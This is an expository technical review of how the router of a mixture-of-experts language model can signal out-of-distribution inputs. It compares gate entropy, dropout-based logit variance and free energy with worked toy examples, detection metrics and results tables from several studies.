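# Detecting distribution shift from the router of a mixture-of-experts language model: gate entropy, logit variance and predicted temperature

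## How a router chooses experts, and how its signals are tested

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or part of a word). A small network in each of these layers, called the router or gate, scores the experts for each token and selects the ones with the highest scores. This design is now common. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that all eighteen non-proprietary models among the top fifty on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, were MoE models.

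Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Language models tend to stay confident under such a shift even when their answers get worse, so a warning that an input is unfamiliar would be useful. The router is a natural place to look for one because it already scores every expert on every token. Researchers have tried three numbers as the warning. Gate entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its probability over the experts. Logit variance measures how uncertain the router's raw scores are. The predicted temperature, which a small added network outputs for each token, flattens or sharpens the router's probabilities. Most of the direct evidence on all three comes from Li's *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, and a later paper by Li and the thesis supervisor, Wicker.

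### From a token to its experts

A standard language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with N smaller ones, called experts. The number of parameters can then grow a great deal while the computation per token stays roughly constant, because only a few experts process each token.

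The token reaches the router as a vector u of D numbers. The router has a weight matrix W with D rows and N columns, one column per expert, and multiplies the two:

l = uW

The result is a list of N raw scores, the logits. Each logit is the dot product of the token's vector with one expert's column, so it is large when the two point in a similar direction. Li accordingly treats each column as the "centroid" of the tokens that suit that expert. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

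p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

The router then keeps the K experts with the highest probabilities and drops the rest. If S is the set it keeps, the layer rescales their probabilities to sum to one and uses them as weights:

g_i = p_i / Σ_{j in S} p_j, and y = Σ_{i in S} g_i E_i(u)

Here E_i(u) is the output of expert i, and y is the output of the layer. The formula in the paper omits the rescaling and weights each expert by p_i. Many models pick the K largest logits first and apply the softmax only to those, which gives the same experts and the same rescaled weights.

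Suppose a toy router has four experts and uses two of them. Let the token be u = (2, 1), and let the four columns of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−1, 1). The dot products of u with these columns are the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, so the probabilities are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The router keeps experts 1 and 2, whose probabilities add up to 0.881. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If expert 1 outputs (3, 0) and expert 2 outputs (1, 2), the layer outputs 0.731 × (3, 0) + 0.269 × (1, 2), or about (2.46, 0.54).

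A second token, u = (0.2, 0.1), points the same way as the first but is ten times shorter. Its logits are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and its probabilities are 0.289, 0.261, 0.236 and 0.214. The router again keeps experts 1 and 2, but their probabilities are now only slightly higher than those of the other two. This difference can't be seen from the list of selected experts, which is the same for both tokens. The signals for detecting shift all depend on information that the top-K step discards, either the shape of the full set of probabilities or the uncertainty of the logits behind them.

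Training also affects that shape. Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, so that the others never learn. To prevent this, developers often add a load-balancing loss, N Σ f_i P_i, where f_i is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. Some also penalise large logits, which keeps the probabilities from becoming too sharp early in training. Neither loss trains the router to detect inputs unlike the training data, so any response to such inputs in its probabilities is a by-product.

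### Why a shift in the data matters at the router

In *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) show when an MoE model stays calibrated after its inputs change and when it does not. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. If a model has a good history expert and a good mathematics expert, one might expect it to cope well with a move from history questions to mathematics questions, since the move should only change how often each expert is used. The paper assumes that every expert is already calibrated on the data the router sends it, so poorly calibrated experts cannot explain any failure.

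The intuition is correct under hard routing, where each input goes to exactly one expert. The model's confidence is the selected expert's confidence, and a shift that only changes how often the router selects each expert does not change the accuracy at any confidence level.

Soft routing blends several experts and loses the guarantee. The final probability is a weighted average, f(x) = Σ r_k(x) f_k(x), where r_k is the router's weight on expert k and f_k is that expert's prediction. Different combinations of weights and predictions can produce the same average. Suppose two combinations both yield a confidence of 0.7, but inputs with the first have a positive label 90% of the time and inputs with the second only 50% of the time. If the two are equally common in training, 70% of the labels are positive overall and the model looks calibrated. If the second becomes three times as common as the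 first, the rate drops to 60% while the model's confidence stays at 0.7, even though no expert has changed its prediction on any input. Wong and colleagues prove that calibration survives every such change in the mix only if the outcome rate within each combination matches the model's confidence, which ordinary training does not require.

Their experiments are less clear-cut than the theorem. They used small models with four experts, each a linear classifier on top of a shared image or text network. On a set of labelled photographs, the soft-routed model had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.055 over all test images and 0.281 on images about which human labellers disagreed. Calibrating each expert separately only lowered the second figure to 0.262, which supports the claim that calibrating the experts is not enough. But a single classifier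 with no router scored 0.276 on the same images, so routing can hardly be the main source of the error there. Training the whole mixture on batches that gave extra weight to its worst examples cut the figure to 0.074 but lowered overall accuracy by about 1.5 points.

A large language model falls between the two cases. It keeps K experts and drops the rest, as in hard routing, but then blends the outputs of those K. The theorem does not apply to it directly, because the blended outputs are internal vectors that pass through many more layers before they become a probability. Wong and colleagues expect the problem to persist and perhaps grow in large sparse models, where there are more combinations to reweight, but they leave testing this to future work.

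The theorem also shows a limit of any detector that scores inputs one at a time. A harmful shift of this kind may consist entirely of familiar inputs in new proportions. Detecting it would require tracking how often the various combinations occur over many inputs. Li and Wicker use gate entropy, logit variance and predicted temperature for a different case, in which the individual input comes from a new source.

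### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A model's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic, and only epistemic uncertainty bears on detecting distribution shift. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, as when a question has two defensible answers, and it remains however much data the model has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Li describes it in Bayesian terms as the width of the probability distribution over the model's weights given the training data. This distribution is wide where the data are thin, because many different weights fit them about equally well.

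A detector of distribution shift needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, but the router's probabilities do not separate it from the other kind. The second token in the toy example got nearly equal probabilities for all four experts. This could arise because training contained many such tokens and all four experts suit them equally, or because it contained nothing like them and the scores mean little. This ambiguity is the main theoretical reason for also looking at the variance of the logits, since two experts can get equal scores even when there is little uncertainty about those scores.

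*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) tested an MoE model whose experts are small adapter modules on inputs that were harder, more ambiguous or both. This shift flattened the router's probabilities. Accuracy fell to 50.3% with a fixed four experts per token, while a router that used more experts when its probabilities were flat reached 53.1% with the same average computation. Because the test inputs mixed difficulty with ambiguity, the flattening could have come from either.

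### Scoring a detector

In-distribution inputs resemble the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source, and researchers roughly divide them into near and far by judging how close their subject is to that of the fine-tuning data. The detector gives each input a score, such as its gate entropy, and the test is whether OOD inputs tend to score higher.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn OOD input scores higher than a randomly drawn in-distribution one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three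 in-distribution inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The OOD input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. In the same example, with inputs ranked from the highest score down, precision is 1 at the first OOD input, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The average of these values, 0.81, is the usual estimate of the area. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common OOD inputs are. Guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.5 when they make up half the test and 0.01 when they make up one input in a hundred, so an AUPRC from a balanced test is a poor guide to what share of alarms will be false when OOD inputs are rare.

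### The shared experiment

Li and Li and Wicker use the same basic test for all three signals. They fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that call for elementary science and common sense, and then show it questions from four other sets. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, both made of school science questions, are the near shifts. The far shifts are MedMCQA, from medical entrance exams, and the professional law questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The thesis lists 500 test questions for each of the four, and the OpenBookQA test split in the paper also has 500. Each comparison is therefore balanced if it uses the full splits, and guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.5. (One passage in the paper's appendix also names SciQ, another science set, as a far shift, but the tables of results do not include it.)

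The thesis tested only Granite, a small model from IBM. The paper added Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE.

| Model | Experts the router chooses from | Active per token | MoE layers | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 3.3 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 24 | 14.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 6 | 27 | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion |

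These are the paper's figures. An appendix to the thesis gives different expert counts for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE, but no experiment there depends on them. Both models also have shared experts that process every token, but the signals concern only the experts the router chooses among.

Training has two stages. The first adapts the model to OpenBookQA with its ordinary, deterministic router. The second starts from that model and trains a modified router, with some source of randomness or an added network, in the ten layers whose expert choices changed most under small amounts of noise. In the paper's version, all other weights stay frozen during the second stage, so any change in behaviour must come from the new router parts. Li and Wicker tuned the training settings on Granite alone and used them unchanged on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE, so the results on those two models are a fair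 check on whether the methods work without tuning for each model.

The Granite results in the thesis and the paper count as one measurement, because the detection scores agree to the third decimal for every router and signal except the gate entropy of the router with a predicted temperature. The two documents nevertheless describe the first stage of training differently. In the thesis, it includes full retraining of the router weights, while the paper describes small trainable add-ons to the attention layers and the experts.

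Neither document gives error bars for the detection scores. With 500 questions on each side, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.017 for an AUROC near 0.65 and about 0.013 for one near 0.84. A difference of 0.01 between two signals is therefore too small to rank them with any confidence, but a difference of 0.1 is large enough.

Li and Wicker read the signal at the final token of each question, the position from which the model predicts its answer letter, and average it over the modified layers, so each question contributes a single number. (For the ordinary router, which has no modified layers, they presumably use the same ten.) The paper's comparison of in-distribution and OOD tokens therefore uses one token per question, and it does not test whether the router could detect an unfamiliar phrase inside a longer text. Every question also goes through the same chat template,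 so the final token is probably the same piece of template text in all five sets. If so, the token itself gives no information about the subject, and anything the router detects there has come from the question through the attention layers.

"Out-of-distribution" also has a narrow meaning here, because it is relative only to the 5,000 OpenBookQA questions used for fine-tuning. All three models had already been pre-trained on large amounts of general text, which very likely included medicine and law.

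The far sets may differ from OpenBookQA in difficulty as well as in subject. When Li and Wicker fine-tuned Granite on each set separately, accuracy with the ordinary router was 74.6% on OpenBookQA and 88.2% on ARC-Challenge, but only 55.0% on MedMCQA. A signal that depended only on how hard a question is could therefore separate medical questions from OpenBookQA quite well. The experiment has no set of questions that are as hard as the far sets but on a familiar subject, so a high score on the far sets could reflect difficulty or unfamiliarity.

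## Gate entropy: how evenly the router spreads its probability

Gate entropy is the Shannon entropy of the router's probabilities for one token:

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

The sum covers all N experts, including those that the top-K step drops. H is zero when one expert has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log N, when all experts have equal probability. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 3.69 for Granite's 40 experts, 4.09 for the 60 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 4.16 for the 64 in DeepSeek-MoE.

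In the toy router with four experts, the first token has probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The four terms of the sum are 0.283, 0.341, 0.213 and 0.110, so its entropy is 0.95. The second token, with probabilities of 0.289, 0.261, 0.236 and 0.214, has an entropy of 1.38, almost the maximum of log 4, or 1.39. Raising e to the power of H converts entropy into an effective number of experts, which is 2.6 for the first token and 4.0 for the second, although the router sends both to the same two experts.

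Gate entropy could help detect unfamiliar inputs because training aligns each expert's column in the router with the tokens that suit that expert. A familiar token should match a few columns well, so the router should give those experts most of the probability. If a token is unlike the training data, it should match no column well, and its logits should be close together, which makes the entropy high. Lee, Shin and Park (2026) state this hypothesis in *Unseen Data Detection using Routing Entropy in Mixture-of-Experts for Autonomous Vehicles*.

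### Results with the ordinary router

Li and Wicker measured how well the gate entropy of the ordinary router separates OpenBookQA questions from the four other sets. These are the AUROC scores:

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU-Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.677 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.637 |

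Every score is above 0.5 by several standard errors, so gate entropy rises on questions from other sources. The four sets rank in the same order in all three models, with the two far shifts above the two near ones. The average AUPRC is slightly lower than the average AUROC, at 0.638, 0.660 and 0.624 for the three models.

However, the signal is weak as an alarm. Its AUROC for law questions on Granite was 0.683. If the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar questions followed normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the OpenBookQA questions would catch only about 17% of the law questions.

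Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the scores. After separate fine-tuning on each set, Granite was more accurate on ARC-Challenge than on OpenBookQA. A signal that followed difficulty alone should therefore be lower on ARC-Challenge and give an AUROC below 0.5, but the AUROC is 0.633. This is only indirect evidence, because ARC-Challenge may be harder for a model trained only on OpenBookQA than for one trained on ARC-Challenge itself.

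Adding randomness to the router hardly improves detection. When Li and Wicker sampled the router's logits and averaged the resulting probabilities, the average AUROC of gate entropy on Granite was between 0.655 and 0.659. This suggests that the problem is what entropy measures.

### Why the separation is weak

Several features of the softmax, the training losses and the token vectors could explain these scores. Some of these features are mathematical facts, but Li and Wicker did not measure how much each contributes.

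Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, because the factor exp(c) cancels:

exp(l_i + c) / Σ_j exp(l_j + c) = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j) = p_i

The logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 therefore give the same entropy, 0.95, as the logits −8, −9, −10 and −11. If a high logit means that a token resembles what an expert usually processes, the second set belongs to a token that resembles nothing any expert processes, yet its probabilities are just as concentrated, so gate entropy cannot detect it. Unfamiliar text may lower all the logits together often enough to account for the low scores, but this is a conjecture.

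Entropy is also a poor measure of how clear the selection is when a router picks several experts. Li and Wicker point out that choosing K experts is a multi-label problem, while the softmax describes a single choice. If a router must pick two experts out of four, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 make the selection completely clear, but their entropy is 0.69. That is higher than the 0.64 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, where two experts tie for second place. A Granite router that divided its probability equally among exactly eight experts would have an entropy of 2.08, more than half the maximum, with no doubt about which eight to use. The effect of this mismatch on detection is unknown.

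A familiar token may also suit many experts equally well. The clearest evidence comes from *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which computes the entropy for each token and averages it over texts in each language. In OLMoE, an open model trained mostly on English text, entropy falls from the early layers to the late ones in every language, but it falls much faster outside English, with a large drop in the final layer. English text therefore ends up with higher entropy, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts for the more familiar language. A likely explanation, which the paper offers but does not test, is that a small set of experts in the final layers specialises in languages other than English, while English text has a broader pool of suitable experts. The model saw enough of the other languages for experts to specialise in them, so these languages are less familiar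 than English but not entirely new. Even so, less training data goes with lower entropy here.

Other studies of language use "routing entropy" to mean how evenly the router uses its experts across many tokens. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) counts how often the router selects each expert over all the tokens in a language and takes the entropy of those shares. If the router puts all its probability on a different expert for each of four tokens, the gate entropy is zero for every token, but the entropy of expert usage is at its maximum. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that usage entropy in a Qwen model with 128 experts is about 5.0 to 5.5 bits, out of a possible 7, and is higher for English than for Hebrew in most layers. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026)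 finds the most concentrated usage on tests of grammar and the most even usage on tests of syntax. These results show that experts specialise, but they don't measure how evenly the router spreads its probability on a single token.

#### The effect of the training losses

The load-balancing loss, N Σ f_i P_i, depends only on each expert's share of the tokens in a batch and its average probability. Suppose a router with four experts picks one expert for each of four tokens. If the router puts all of its probability on a different expert for each token, every f_i and P_i is 1/4, and the loss is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If it gives every expert a probability of 1/4 for every token, the loss is also 1. The loss therefore does not determine the entropy of the router's probabilities for any one token. It does push probability away from overused experts, on familiar and unfamiliar tokens alike.

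In *Uncertainty-Aware Routing for Principled Alignment with MoE Dynamics*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 1.2 billion parameters each and varied the weight of the load-balancing loss between 0.001 and 0.01. A strong loss kept the logits small and made the experts more alike. Small logits give flatter probabilities, so the experiment supports the claim that load balancing changes gate entropy for reasons unrelated to the novelty of the input. This may hide unfamiliar inputs, but that is a conjecture.

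The penalty on large logits that some developers add is called the router z-loss. For a batch of T tokens, it is

L_Z = (1/T) Σ_t (log Σ_i exp(l_{t,i}))²

For the first toy token, the logarithm is 2.44, so that token's term is 5.95. This loss constrains the overall level of the logits more than the differences between them. The logits 0, −20, −20 and −20 incur almost no penalty, although the resulting probabilities have nearly zero entropy. The z-loss may make a router's probabilities flatter in practice, but it does not require them to be flat.

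#### Long vectors

A linear router computes its logits as dot products, so multiplying a token's vector by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number. If the number is greater than 1, the differences between the logits grow and the entropy falls, unless all the logits are equal. The vectors of the two toy tokens differ only in length, which is why their entropies differ (0.95 and 1.38). Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 has the opposite effect, so a predicted temperature changes gate entropy.

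An unfamiliar token with a long vector could therefore get concentrated probabilities. In the architecture Li describes, however, layer normalisation rescales the vector just before it reaches the router. This gives every vector about the same length, apart from learned weights on individual coordinates, so a tenfold difference is very unlikely. The effect of vector length is certain for a linear router without normalisation, but probably small in the models tested.

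#### Token identity and subject

A router might respond mainly to the token itself and only slightly to the subject of the text. *OpenMoE* (2024), a study of a family of open MoE models, found that tokens with the same ID (the number of a word or word piece in the vocabulary) went to the same few experts in very different sentences, a pattern it called "Context-independent Specialization". If this always held, a common word would get the same probabilities in a legal text as in a school science question, and only unusual vocabulary could change the gate entropy.

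More recent work gives partial support. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts*, say that existing routers usually rely on shallow or isolated token representations, so they propose one that draws on more context. Their router chose experts more consistently and improved performance on language tasks, which is indirect evidence that ordinary routers use too little context. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) associates specialisation by topic with models that make one routing decision for a whole sequence. Routing each token separately tends to produce finer divisions.

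Li and Wicker's results count against the strict version of the claim. They read the router at the final token, which is probably the same in every question, so a router that followed token identity alone would have an AUROC of 0.5. The actual scores are between 0.60 and 0.72, which indicates that some information about the question reaches the router.

A weaker version could still be true, in which token identity determines most of each logit and only a small part varies with the subject. That would produce a real but weak signal like the one observed. This could be tested by comparing how much the same token's logits vary between subjects with how much logits vary between tokens.

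### What free energy keeps

Chen and colleagues treat gate entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, meaning competition between experts that all seem suitable. For epistemic uncertainty they use a different quantity computed from the same logits, the Helmholtz free energy:

F(l) = −τ log Σ_i exp(l_i / τ)

Here τ is a fixed temperature. At τ = 1, the free energy is the negative of the logarithm in the z-loss. High logits produce a low free energy, which Chen and colleagues interpret as strong evidence that some expert suits the token.

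Free energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding c to every logit lowers the free energy by c. The logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 have a free energy of −2.44 and an entropy of 0.95. Subtracting 10 from each logit raises the free energy to 7.56 but leaves the entropy unchanged.

Chen and colleagues combine gate entropy and free energy to describe four cases. When free energy is low, low entropy means that a token clearly suits certain experts, and high entropy means that it suits several experts well. When free energy is high, high entropy means that the router has no evidence for any expert and spreads its probability evenly. Low entropy with high free energy means that the router gives some experts much more probability than others without much evidence for any of them. Gate entropy alone misses this last case, which Chen and colleagues compare to hallucination.

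For the probabilities to be concentrated without evidence, the logits must lie far below zero and still differ from one another. Their account of this case needs a correction, because they suggest that an unfamiliar token's logits may all be small in magnitude and still give low entropy. Logits close to zero give nearly equal probabilities, and so high entropy, as the second toy token shows.

The level of the logits is also questionable evidence. The softmax ignores that level, so the loss on the model's predictions does not directly train the router to raise it for familiar tokens. Free energy does depend on the level, and in Chen and colleagues' measurements it was low at the start of training, rose sharply as the experts began to specialise, and then settled well above its starting value. An untrained router with eight experts and logits near zero has a free energy of about −log 8, or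 −2.08. The trained router had higher free energy than the untrained one, so high free energy cannot always indicate a lack of knowledge.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to a conflict between expert specialisation and the load-balancing loss. Alternatively, the level may have drifted because little in training controlled it. The z-loss would control it, since the z-loss is the average squared free energy at τ = 1. A model trained with a strong z-loss should have a free energy near zero on familiar tokens, so an unfamiliar token might stand out by having either a higher or a lower free energy. Both suggestions are conjectures.

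Chen and colleagues used either entropy or free energy to measure uncertainty and gave uncertain tokens more experts. In a small model with eight experts, two of them normally active, this raised the average accuracy score on ten benchmarks from 41.7 to 42.6 with 6% more computation. Applying the load-balancing loss mainly to uncertain tokens raised the score to 43.1 with no extra computation. These scores don't measure how well free energy separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

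Some evidence on that question comes from image classifiers, where researchers apply the same formula to the output logits. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes. Free energy had an average AUROC of 0.880 over three sets of unfamiliar images, against 0.867 for one minus the largest output probability. It was better on two sets but worse on photographs of house numbers, at 0.838 against 0.859. Restoring the discarded level therefore helps only a little, and not always, even where a network's logits represent the classes it was trained to recognise.

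### Routers with sigmoid scores

Some newer models do not apply a softmax to the router's logits. DeepSeek-V3, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, converts each logit into a separate score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−l_i))

One score can rise without lowering the others, so several can be close to 1 at once, or all can be close to 0. They do not form a probability distribution, so computing an entropy first requires dividing each score by the total, q_i = s_i / Σ_j s_j.

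This entropy differs from that of a softmax router with the same logits. The toy logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 give sigmoid scores of 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 and 0.269, which add up to 2.381. Dividing by that sum gives shares of 0.370, 0.307, 0.210 and 0.113. Their entropy is 1.30, compared with 0.95 under the softmax, so a threshold chosen for one kind of router cannot be reused for the other.

The entropy of a sigmoid router also depends on the level of the logits, but in an unhelpful direction. If every logit rises by 10, all four scores are close to 1, their shares are almost equal, and the entropy is close to its maximum of 1.39. If every logit falls by 10, the sigmoid is almost the same as the exponential function, so the shares match the softmax probabilities and the entropy drops back to 0.95. A token that suits no expert could therefore have lower entropy than one that suits every expert.

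Dividing by the total discards the sum of the raw scores, which is 2.38 for the original logits and only 0.0005 after the reduction of 10. That sum, or the largest single score, may therefore be a better sign of unfamiliarity than the entropy. This is a conjecture from the formula. The definition of gate entropy that Li and Wicker tested assumes a softmax, and the DeepSeek-MoE model in their experiment is an earlier design than DeepSeek-V3.

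DeepSeek-V3 balances the load partly by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score when it selects experts, but not when it weights their outputs. The raw and biased scores can therefore have different entropies, and only the biased scores determine which experts process the token.

### Results from image models

Results for router signals vary much more in image models than in language models. Lee and colleagues got the most favourable ones, with a model that labels every part of a driving scene. They replaced one feed-forward network in the last decoder layer with an MoE layer of eight experts, two active at a time. They trained the model on 20,000 simulated daytime images and tested it on five kinds of unfamiliar image. The model produces many outputs per image, so they averaged the entropies to get one score.

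| Unfamiliar images | Gate entropy (AUROC) | Output entropy (AUROC) | Sum of the two (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night scenes | 0.984 | 0.860 | 0.995 |
| Heavy fog | 0.792 | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| Blur | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.891 |
| Random black pixels | 0.932 | 0.724 | 0.960 |
| Real photographs | 0.996 | 0.897 | 1.000 |

Gate entropy was far better at detecting night scenes, black pixels and real photographs than the entropy of the model's predictions (output entropy). With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, gate entropy accepted 2.3% of the real photographs, while output entropy accepted 26.3%. On blurred images the two had about equal AUROC, but adding them together raised it considerably, which suggests that they fail on different images. In heavy fog, gate entropy was much worse than output entropy, and adding it to output entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.936. Lee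 and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

The high scores may be consistent with the low ones in language models. The new router was trained only on simulated daytime driving, so night scenes and real photographs were outside its training data, whereas the language models' pre-training data very likely included medical and legal text. An average over many outputs is also likely to be steadier than a value from one token. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both suggest that a shift in subject is harder for gate entropy to detect than a large change in an image's appearance.

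Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, tested a subtler shift in driving images and found that gate entropy was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar images. The two experts in their model were complete networks, one trained on city streets and the other on highways. They froze both networks and trained a gate to weight their predictions. The unfamiliar images came from the same dataset but showed road scenes that fitted neither category, so one might expect the gate to weight the two experts more evenly on them.

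The experiment provides limited evidence about language models for two reasons. Its gate has only two experts, so its entropy cannot exceed 0.69 and its output shows little beyond a preference for one of them. Pavlitska and colleagues also judged the signal by its calibration and did not report an AUROC, so their result cannot be ranked against the others.

Ray makes a more direct comparison, but with a slightly different signal. The MoE version of the CIFAR-10 classifier had five small experts on top of a shared ResNet-18, a standard image network, and blended the outputs of all five. The score was one minus the largest gate weight. Like entropy, it is high when the weights are even, but it ignores how the remaining weight is distributed. Weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 get the same score as weights of 0.5, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, although the second set has twice the entropy.

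The gate score's average AUROC was 0.705, much lower than the 0.867 for the largest output probability in a separate standard network. The gate score reached 0.721 on house numbers and 0.644 on photographs of other kinds of object, compared with 0.859 and 0.827 for the standard network. Even on random noise, the gate score reached only 0.749, compared with 0.914 for the standard network. The MoE model was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 88.4% against 87.1%, so lower accuracy cannot explain the gap. But the two networks were trained separately, and Ray gives no detection score for the MoE model's own output probabilities.

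## Logit variance measured by sampling the router

An ordinary router produces one set of logits for each token, but measuring their variance requires several. One way to get them is to treat the router's weight matrix W as uncertain, draw several versions of it and compute the logits with each. The variance is high when a token's logits differ widely between versions. Li tried drawing the versions with dropout, weight averaging and an ensemble of routers, but detection scores exist only for dropout.

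### The dropout router

Dropout switches off random parts of a network's input. Developers normally use it during training and turn it off afterwards, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so that each pass gives a slightly different result. The dropout router processes a token in four steps:

1. It sets each coordinate of the token's vector u to zero with probability p = 0.05. Standard dropout also divides the remaining coordinates by 0.95, which keeps the average unchanged.
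2. It multiplies the result by W to get a vector of logits, l_s.
3. It repeats this with new random choices until it has S = 35 vectors of logits.
4. It applies the softmax to each vector, averages the 35 sets of probabilities and selects the K experts with the highest averages.

Granite's token vectors have 1,536 coordinates, so each pass removes about 77 of them. Removing coordinate d has the same effect as setting row d of W to zero, which is why this counts as sampling the weights. The signal is the total variance of the logits around their mean, l̄:

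V(u) = (1/(S−1)) Σ_s ||l_s − l̄||²

Li and Wicker describe this as the variance of the vector's norm, but their formula is the total variance, which agrees with the thesis. The two can differ a great deal. For example, the logit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same norm, so the variance of the norm is zero, but their total variance is 1.

Li trains the router with dropout and a penalty on large weights. Under certain assumptions, this approximates Bayesian inference, so Li interprets the variance as epistemic uncertainty.

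Before Li used the variance of a dropout router as a warning, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used it to improve routing in a model that removes rain and snow from images. In *Efficient Deweather Mixture-of-Experts with Uncertainty-aware Feature-wise Linear Modulation*, they passed each token through the router several times with dropout, used the mean and variance of the results to rescale the router's weights, and added a loss that penalised high variance. In a standard MoE model, this router raised the average image quality only from 28.40 to 28.43 decibels.

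### Detection scores

These are the AUROC scores for separating OpenBookQA questions from the four other sets, with both signals taken from the same dropout router:

| Model | Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU-Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Logit variance | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| Granite | Gate entropy | 0.612 | 0.632 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.655 |
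| Qwen1.5-MoE | Logit variance | 0.637 | 0.701 | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.742 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Gate entropy | 0.632 | 0.651 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Logit variance | 0.594 | 0.660 | 0.766 | 0.778 | 0.700 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Gate entropy | 0.602 | 0.622 | 0.670 | 0.672 | 0.642 |

On the medical and legal questions, logit variance beats gate entropy by about 0.10 in every model, well beyond the sampling error. The gain on ARC-Challenge is between 0.04 and 0.05. On ARC-Easy, the two measures show no clear difference in AUROC, and logit variance has a lower AUPRC by almost 0.02 in all three models. Logit variance therefore helps mainly when the subject is far from the fine-tuning data.

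Logit variance is still a modest detector. Under the same normal approximation as before, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 31% of the law questions on Granite, compared with about 17% for gate entropy.

### What dropout variance measures

For a fixed token, the expected value of V(u) has an exact formula. Dropout multiplies each coordinate u_d by a random factor m_d, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1−p) otherwise. The mean of m_d is 1 and the mean of its square is 1/(1−p), so its variance is

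1/(1−p) − 1 = p/(1−p)

The logit of expert i is Σ_d m_d u_d W_di. The factors are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

Var(l_i) = p/(1−p) · Σ_d u_d² W_di²

Summing over the experts gives the total:

E[V(u)] = p/(1−p) · Σ_d u_d² ||W_d||²

Here W_d is the row of W for coordinate d. With p = 0.05, the factor in front is 0.053. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) gives this variance for a single linear score. Its printed formula has an extra factor of ½, but the next equation is consistent only with the version above. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) has the same term for linear regression, without the ½.

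Dropout variance is therefore a weighted squared length of the token's vector. One can compute it from u and W in a single step, without any sampling. The 35 samples only add noise to it, of perhaps 8% in one layer if the variation is spread evenly over ten independent directions. (The formula requires u to be the same in all 35 passes. That is true if each router draws its samples and averages them before the token moves on, as the thesis describes.)

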